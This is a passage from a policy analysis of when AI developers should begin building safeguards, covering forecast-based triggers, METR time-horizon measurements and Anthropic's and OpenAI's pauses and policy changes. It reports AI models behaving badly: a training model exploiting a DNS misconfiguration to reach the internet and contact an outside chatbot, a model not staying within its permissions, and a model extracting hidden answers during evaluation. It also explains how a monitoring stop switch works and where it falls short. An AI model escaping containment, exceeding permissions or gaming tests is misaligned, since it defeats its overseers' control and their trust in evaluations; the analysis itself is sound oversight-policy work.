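That conflict of interest is the most serious objection. A developer can avoid starting work by forecasting a later date, and when the forecast is near the trigger, a small change is enough. If the developer's honest median in the example were 10 months, the chance of a crossing within 6 months would be 23 percent, and work on the filter would start. Reporting a median of 12 months instead would lower the chance to 16 percent and postpone the work, and nobody outside the company could prove that the forecast was dishonest.

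The same trick is harder with a slow safeguard. To postpone the 18-month security programme at a p of 20 percent, the developer would have to move its median from 12 months to more than 32, and forecasts from outsiders or its own staff would expose a gap that large. Forecast-based triggers are therefore hardest to game for slow safeguards, which need them most. Test-based triggers work well anyway in the cases where forecasts are easiest to game, though developers can manipulate those too, for example by updating an alert threshold as a model approaches it.

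Auditors would also have trouble judging a company's forecasts. If a company forecasts a 16 percent chance of a crossing and the crossing happens, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, and auditors would need many forecasts to see a pattern. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that enforcement already faces this kind of difficulty, because the AI Office has to apply definitions that companies partly set for themselves and that are hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show a company's choices without dictating them. For a forecast-based trigger, the company would disclose the lead time, the value of p, who makes the forecast and how often they update it.

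With those numbers on record, an auditor can check whether the company used its latest test results and training plans, and whether work began when the probability passed p, without having to judge whether the forecast was right. Companies' own accounts won't be enough for these checks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's new risk reports and safety roadmap but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

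The AI Office has had the power to demand documents since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests on 29 August, some of them about safety, security and monitoring. Companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office could use the same power to request the analysis behind a company's timeline estimate. An honest mistake would be safe, since the code treats information about future plans as subject to change, but a company that gave the regulator a different forecast from the one its managers used would risk a fine.

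The remaining objection is that forecasts will make developers pay for safeguards they don't need. With a p of 20 percent, up to four out of five safeguards could be ready before models need them, even if every forecast is accurate. Unlike aid for a flood that misses a village, these safeguards can still be useful later, because a capability that doesn't arrive this year will often arrive the next. If the developer in the example starts its filter today, there is an 84 percent chance that the filter will be ready before models cross the threshold, but only a 16 percent chance that they still won't have crossed it after two years. The developer does have to pay to keep the filter up to date in the meantime.

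Cost matters more to people who doubt that the dangerous capability is coming. A forecast-based trigger reopens the argument over timelines that if-then commitments avoided, since a company that expects the capability in two years and a critic who expects it in twenty will not accept the same start date. Developers can limit the dispute by using forecasts only where tests can't give enough notice. A test result could still start work on a filter that takes six months, and the developer would need a forecast only for something like the chip feature, which takes three years.

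## How accurate are the forecasts a trigger would rely on?

Forecasters have mostly predicted that dangerous abilities would arrive later than they did, in one case by more than five years, but a well-known scenario of very fast progress predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Misjudging the speed of progress can reduce a developer's notice by more than a year, which is nearly as long as a broad security programme takes.

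### Forecasts that were too slow

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virus experiments. Most participants expected this only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

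The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. A developer that had relied on their forecast of when AI would do so to schedule a misuse filter would not have started building it for years. OpenAI's warning in February 2025 that its models were close to helping novices was a much better guide, probably because its staff could test models that outsiders had not seen.

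The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked them to forecast the longest time horizon at 80 percent success that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

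That was still below the experts' median, so their forecast could have come true if progress had nearly stopped until December. But growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over those eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, so the experts' median matched METR's long-run trend. METR had already reported faster growth in recent years, though.

Some of the forecast error came from starting with old data. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model and sometimes publishes much later, so outsiders don't have current measurements. A developer can avoid this part of the error by starting from its newest internal model.

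### Forecasts that were too fast

The AI Futures Project published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 and graded its predictions for that year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For example, it had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent.

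The grade depends on the method. A simple average gave 75 percent, but almost half of the predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. Time horizons grew at 66 percent of the pace shown on the scenario's original graph, which contained an error, and at 104 percent of the pace shown on a corrected version. In July 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to about 75 percent.

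If progress runs at 65 percent of the expected pace, a capability predicted to arrive in 20 months takes about 31. A safeguard timed to the forecast would then be ready about 11 months early.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have also moved their predicted date for "weakly general AI" later. Nobody can score that forecast until the question is settled, so the revision shows only that the forecasters now think their previous date was too early.

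Assessments of a forecast's accuracy can change within months. AI 2027 predicts that AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Early that year, the AI Futures Project judged this part of the scenario to be behind schedule. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's index of model capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its figure isn't directly comparable to the scenario's, since it covers progress from every cause, but it made the prediction look less premature.

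Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the July breakout, had forecast a much smaller speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't fully check the new estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites two economists who think increased spending explains much of the acceleration.

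### Why METR's doubling times differ

METR has published doubling times for the 50 percent time horizon that range from 89 days to about seven months. They differ mainly because the trends start in different years. Progress sped up, so a trend that starts in 2024 is steeper than one that starts in 2019. The estimates also depend on the set of tasks, which METR expanded from 170 to 228 in January 2026 before recalculating the trends (METR, 2026).

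| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Four doublings, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 26 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 17 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 12 months |

With the new tasks, the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The trend therefore became steeper although no model had changed. For a threshold four doublings away, the change of tasks alone shortened the forecast based on models since 2024 by almost three months. The row for 2019 barely changed because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

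The UK government's AI Security Institute calculated the figure of about four months differently in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It used METR's data for 80 percent success, starting with the first reasoning models in late 2024, and got 4.2 months, or 4 with Claude Mythos Preview included. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing the 89-day figure.

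A developer planning its next safeguard should give the recent trend more weight, since it better reflects the current pace. But the recent trend is based on few models, so one unusual model can change it a lot.

Even measurements of a single model's time horizon are uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12 hours. If the true value is at the top of that range, the model is 1.2 doublings closer to the danger point than it appears. At four months per doubling, that means almost five months less notice.

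### Why the measurements stop at 16 hours

METR estimates a model's time horizon by plotting the model's success rate against the time each task takes a person, fitting a curve, and finding the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. The method needs tasks that the model often fails. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer, so one or two results could move the estimate by many hours. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

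In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are too high, recent models look more capable than they are and progress looks faster than it is. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answers, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

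AISI has the same difficulty measuring hacking ability. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI can still calculate a horizon only because it limits how much text a model may process on each task. Without the limit, models succeed too often for the calculation to work.

In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these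 abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### What a wrong doubling time costs

AISI's estimates for hacking show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

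AISI had checked whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check was sensible, but it could only test the estimate against models that already existed. The actual revisions were much larger than this range suggested.

If a threshold is n doublings away, the notice a developer loses is

lost notice = n × (expected doubling time − actual doubling time)

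A threshold four doublings away would be reached in 32 months if each doubling takes 8 months, but in about 19 months if each takes 4.7, which leaves about 13 fewer months to prepare. The table compares both lead times with the time needed for three safeguards. A negative number means the safeguard would be late even if work started immediately.

| Safeguard | Building time | Time to spare with 32 months | Time to spare with 19 months |
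|---|---|---|---|
| First strong misuse filter | 7 months | 25 months | 12 months |
| Broad security hardening | 16 months | 16 months | 3 months |
| SL5 through a national programme | 24 to 36 months | 8 to −4 months | −5 to −17 months |

These figures leave out testing and approval. If those take a combined four months, as in the earlier 32-hour example, the hardening programme is a month late in the last column, but the filter is still comfortably early.

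The same revision takes away more time the further the trigger is from the threshold, from 3.3 months at one doubling to 26 months at eight. Slow safeguards need the earliest triggers, so forecast errors affect them most.

A developer can use past revisions to decide how much reserve it needs. AISI's first revision cut its estimate of the doubling time by about 40 percent. A developer that allowed for another cut of that size would plan for a doubling time of about 2.8 months, so four doublings would take about 11 months. That would leave time for a filter, but the developer would have to begin the hardening programme immediately and accept that the programme might finish late.

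### Does general progress predict a dangerous ability?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, scored the predictions that 421 people had made about AI in 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for machine-learning engineering and difficult mathematics. On Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions, they expected a top score of 62 percent, but the best model reached 82 percent. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to High, and OpenAI did raise it.

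Many of the forecasters had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with weapons, and some had expected companies to avoid reporting alarming results. They had to predict OpenAI's judgement as well as its models' abilities, because OpenAI first applied the High rating as a precaution. A developer forecasting when it will reach its own threshold has a similar problem if the threshold depends on what its managers can "rule out".

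These forecasters expected unusually fast AI progress, and half thought AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later, so a regulator has little reason to choose forecasters by their general outlook on AI.

A general index can help when specific tests no longer have hard enough tasks. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and according to Naam, each five-point gain has corresponded to about one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. He describes an estimate, made with Anthropic's version of the index, that the strongest models can complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours.

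Naam thinks such estimates are far too high for real work. He calculates that models reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. By his account, the index overstates OpenAI's figure by a factor of 33, or about five doublings. At four months per doubling, a developer relying on the index could start its safeguards 20 months early if the danger comes from automating real research. Part of the gap arises because METR's task times are for people new to a project, and someone who already knows the work can be much faster.

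The gap between AI's test scores and its performance in real work probably varies by danger. An attack on a computer either works or fails, so developers can train models on hacking much as they do on coding, and test scores should carry over fairly well. Choosing a promising research direction is harder to check. For laboratory work, a research group called Active Site ran a trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory tasks, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the results. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. The forecasters who were years late on the virology test were not necessarily late on the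 ability that the test stands in for.

Time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, according to one of the main researchers behind the method, writing for METR (2026). They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer than for software tasks. If both horizons double every four months, computer use trails software by 21 to 27 months. A general index therefore can't replace tests of the dangerous ability itself. AISI says that even its own hacking data cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

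### Deciding with a wide range

Long-range forecasts are even more uncertain. The institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century. The panel gave a 25 percent chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption about how the growth of time horizons will speed up moves the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

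A wide forecast range can still be enough to decide when to start work on a safeguard. Suppose a developer believes only that a threshold is 12 to 32 months away. Wherever in that range the threshold falls, work on a chip feature that takes three years has to start now, and work on a filter that takes seven months can wait a little. The developer needs a better forecast only for the 16-month hardening programme. If started now, that programme would finish four months late if the threshold were 12 months away and 16 months early if it were 32 months away. Under the probability rule, the developer would start it now unless it thought the early dates very unlikely.

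A range that straddles the threshold is harder to act on. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires AI progress at twice the normal rate, and METR's estimate of 1.9 times has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the threshold has probably been crossed, according to Zvi. Someone else could conclude from the same interval that it hasn't, because Anthropic does not say how confident it must be that the threshold has been crossed.

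## What can a developer do when safeguards are late?

A developer whose safeguard isn't ready when a model becomes dangerous can stop training, hold back the release, give access only to vetted users, rely on interim safeguards, or go ahead and accept the risk. The delays developers have announced so far lasted between eleven days and about four months. Delays of that length can be enough to finish a nearly ready filter, but not to build a secure data centre.

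Suppose a developer finishes training a dangerous model on 1 January. Its misuse filter will be ready on 1 June, five months late, and its stronger protection for model weights will be ready on 1 April of the following year, fifteen months late.

| Option | Time it buys in the example | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training before the model is dangerous | All fifteen months, if the developer stays stopped | Older models and research methods |
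| Hold back the release | The five months the filter needs | The weights, and anything the model can do inside the company |
| Admit vetted users first | Part of the five months | The same, plus misuse by vetted users or through their stolen accounts |
| Use interim safeguards | Until attackers or the model get round them | Whatever the interim measure doesn't cover |
| Go ahead | None | Everything the missing safeguards should prevent |

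### Stopping training

Stopping protects against theft only if the developer stops before the model gains the dangerous ability, so 1 January is too late in the example.

A developer whose safeguards are late can delay pretraining its next model, since a model that doesn't exist yet can't be stolen or misused. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

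Anthropic has also moved staff to safety work and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. More than 100 employees are joining the dozens already moved. But its broad security hardening programme isn't due to finish until July 2027, so unless Anthropic extends the delay, it will start training the next model about six months earlier.

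Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The blogger does believe the company delayed something, because its stock-market prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models on 9 November.

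In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days as an emergency response. On 20 September, a research model in training had exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. It contacted an outside chatbot, and a second model monitoring the training detected this.

OpenAI ended its pause on 1 October after disconnecting the models from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The pause, its second in three months, lasted eleven days. That was enough time to close a known hole in the containment but would not have been enough to build any of the slower safeguards.

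### Holding back the release

A developer can delay a release for as long as it can bear the commercial loss, and customers without access can't misuse the model. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

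OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for a different reason. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. Filtering customers' requests would not fix this, so the developer has to change the model or restrict what it can access.

Delaying release until the filter is ready does not prevent theft of the model, and staff can still use it internally, which can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that was available only to a limited number of people inside the company. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring that follows a whole task, then restored limited access.

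A withheld model can also help build a more dangerous successor. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Two weeks gives staff time to examine a new model, but not to build much. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

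### Letting defenders in first

While Anthropic delayed Mythos, it gave vetted defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software before its wider release. Google and OpenAI have since limited access to their strongest hacking tools in a similar way.

Giving defenders a head start reduces the harm a model can do later, because attackers can't use a flaw that has been repaired. It works only if defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers gain access, and there are many to repair. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a number Amodei considers representative of what AI is uncovering across the industry. Organisations outside the programme get a head start only if the defenders inside it repair software that everyone uses.

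Giving a few vetted researchers early access to a model works much better against hacking than against biological weapons. A software company can release a fix within days, but nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that quickly. For a model that helps with biological weapons, early access mainly keeps other people out, which is useful but doesn't make the eventual release any safer.

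### Interim safeguards

An interim safeguard is usually a cruder version of the missing one. A developer can block whole subjects instead of individual dangerous requests, disconnect a model from the internet, or limit access to the weights to a few staff. These restrictions are quick to impose, but they also block legitimate uses by users and researchers.

OpenAI's Control Room, described by The Insider, is a stop switch for a model that misbehaves during research. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from the Control Room before it produces an answer. If staff or an automatic monitor have stopped the job, the request fails. The model can continue for up to 35 seconds after a job is stopped, because the software stores permissions briefly. If the Control Room breaks down, all requests fail until it works again. OpenAI applied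 this rule to its most advanced models first.

The switch limits the damage a model can do once somebody has noticed the problem, but it doesn't protect against behaviour the monitor misses. It also wouldn't stop a thief from running stolen weights on other computers. The closest thing to an interim safeguard against theft is to store the model offline and not use it, but the developer then loses nearly all of the model's value until the real protection is ready.

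### Going ahead

A developer that goes ahead without either safeguard leaves one gap open for five months and the other for fifteen. Its best argument is that competitors already offer similar models, so one more adds little risk. This argument may hold for a model that lags behind its rivals, but it is much weaker for the most capable model on the market. If every developer makes it, the total risk can grow while each company's share looks small.

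Anthropic lets itself use this argument only under certain conditions. If it judges the risk from the whole industry's systems to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These conditions make the decision more visible, but they don't supply the missing safeguard.

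Weak safeguards can lead to legal action later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the July attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations.

### How a firm promise replaces notice

If a developer is certain to stop at the capability threshold, lead time determines how long the pause lasts, not how long a dangerous model goes unprotected.

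In the earlier 32-hour example, an 18-month safeguard required a warning level of 42 minutes. If the developer is certain to pause, it needs notice only for testing and deciding, which take four months, or one doubling. The warning level then rises to 16 hours, but the developer may have to stop for 18 months.

A pause reduces the notice a developer needs only by the time the developer would really stop for. If it would stop for six weeks at most, it can subtract six weeks from the 22 months of notice it needs, which raises the warning level from 42 minutes to about 55.

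### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a commitment, stated in version 2.2, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the stronger safeguards are recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

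Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise is that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that a single company can't build some of the protections. This is a fair point about SL5, but a weaker reason to drop the promise for measures a company can build alone.

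Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

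"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, so neither promise covers a model that is dangerous only because it helps with biological weapons. They also don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Amodei writes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

That situation may already have arisen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. The company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have security close to SL4 at this threshold. Its old promise would probably have required it to reach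 an adequate standard or stop. Under the new policy, the six-week delay appears to have been voluntary.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without restoring the promise. In version 3.1, it made clearer that it can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The latest version appears to be 3.4, from July 2026. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could speed up model development beyond the company's ability to build and test safeguards, and said it was considering an update to preserve human control over that development.

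### The critics' answer

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin doubts Anthropic partly because it no longer has unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos and aggressive filtering of biological requests. Thezvi agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

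Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes delays, but planners can't rely on it as they could on a firm promise to delay. Such a promise would let them set the warning level without allowing time to build safeguards. Without one, they have to guess from past behaviour whether the company will delay next time and for how long, and the record supports a guess of a few months at most.

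Critics also question whether a lone pause would do as much harm as Anthropic fears. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that a company racing to lead makes others race too, so staying in front also creates safety risks. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can still influence its rivals' safety practices from behind, though less strongly.

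He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement therefore depends on how much influence a company loses by falling a few months behind, which neither side has measured.

### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

OpenAI is trying to replace some long pauses with checks at fixed points. It published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, while its training was stopped. The paper proposes that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration because each new level of capability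 brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages. During research, models stay in isolated environments without live internet access. During internal use, employees can connect a model to the wider internet and the company's messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and live monitoring. For outside users, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. OpenAI admits that safety cases slow its releases.

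When development is split into separate stages, a late safeguard doesn't have to stop all of them. In the example, the missing filter would block only the release, and researchers could continue if their containment was sound. But the missing weight protection would have to block the research stage too, since the weights exist from then on. If staff first discover at a review that a safeguard is missing, they already need it and still have to build it.

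How strict the reviews are depends on the people who approve them. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to let four outside groups examine its work, and that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This gives outsiders some evidence about whether the checks work, but no power for them to stop a run has been announced.

### Building on demand or building early

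A developer can start building a safeguard when the trigger fires and pause if the safeguard is late. It can also build the safeguard early and switch it on when models need it, as the SL5 Task Force proposes for the strongest security. Waiting for the trigger avoids paying for protection that turns out to be unnecessary, but risks a long pause.

Suppose a secure site costs $300 million and takes 18 months to build, and each month of a pause costs the developer $50 million. If the developer waits to build until the dangerous capability arrives, the site and the pause together cost $1.2 billion, but the developer spends nothing if the capability never arrives. Building the site two years early, with upkeep of $5 million a month, costs $420 million either way. Building early is cheaper on average if the chance of needing the site is above 35 percent.

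The result depends on the developer actually pausing. If it would go ahead without the site, building on demand costs it only $300 million, and other people bear the risk during the 18 months. A firm promise to pause therefore gives a company a financial reason to build early, and Anthropic weakened that reason when it dropped the promise. It now relies on public goals that it grades itself and calls "not hard commitments". Those goals have led to some early work. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic automated the testing of its filters because it might later face more sophisticated attackers than its paid testers could imitate.

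The developer normally pays for unused protection, and the expense is large enough to affect competition. For example, OpenAI added wider monitoring in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, and predicts smaller profit margins and a higher barrier for new developers. Under proposals such as Nevo's national programme, taxpayers would pay part of the cost of the strongest security.

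Regulation could spread the burden by applying the same requirement to every competitor. Mathur reports that Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess security, alignment and monitoring before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Regulators could block either step if the risk were unacceptable. Domestic rivals would no longer be able to save money or get ahead of a careful developer by proceeding without safeguards. Developers in countries without such a law could still continue, so the competitive argument against waiting would remain but would apply to fewer companies.
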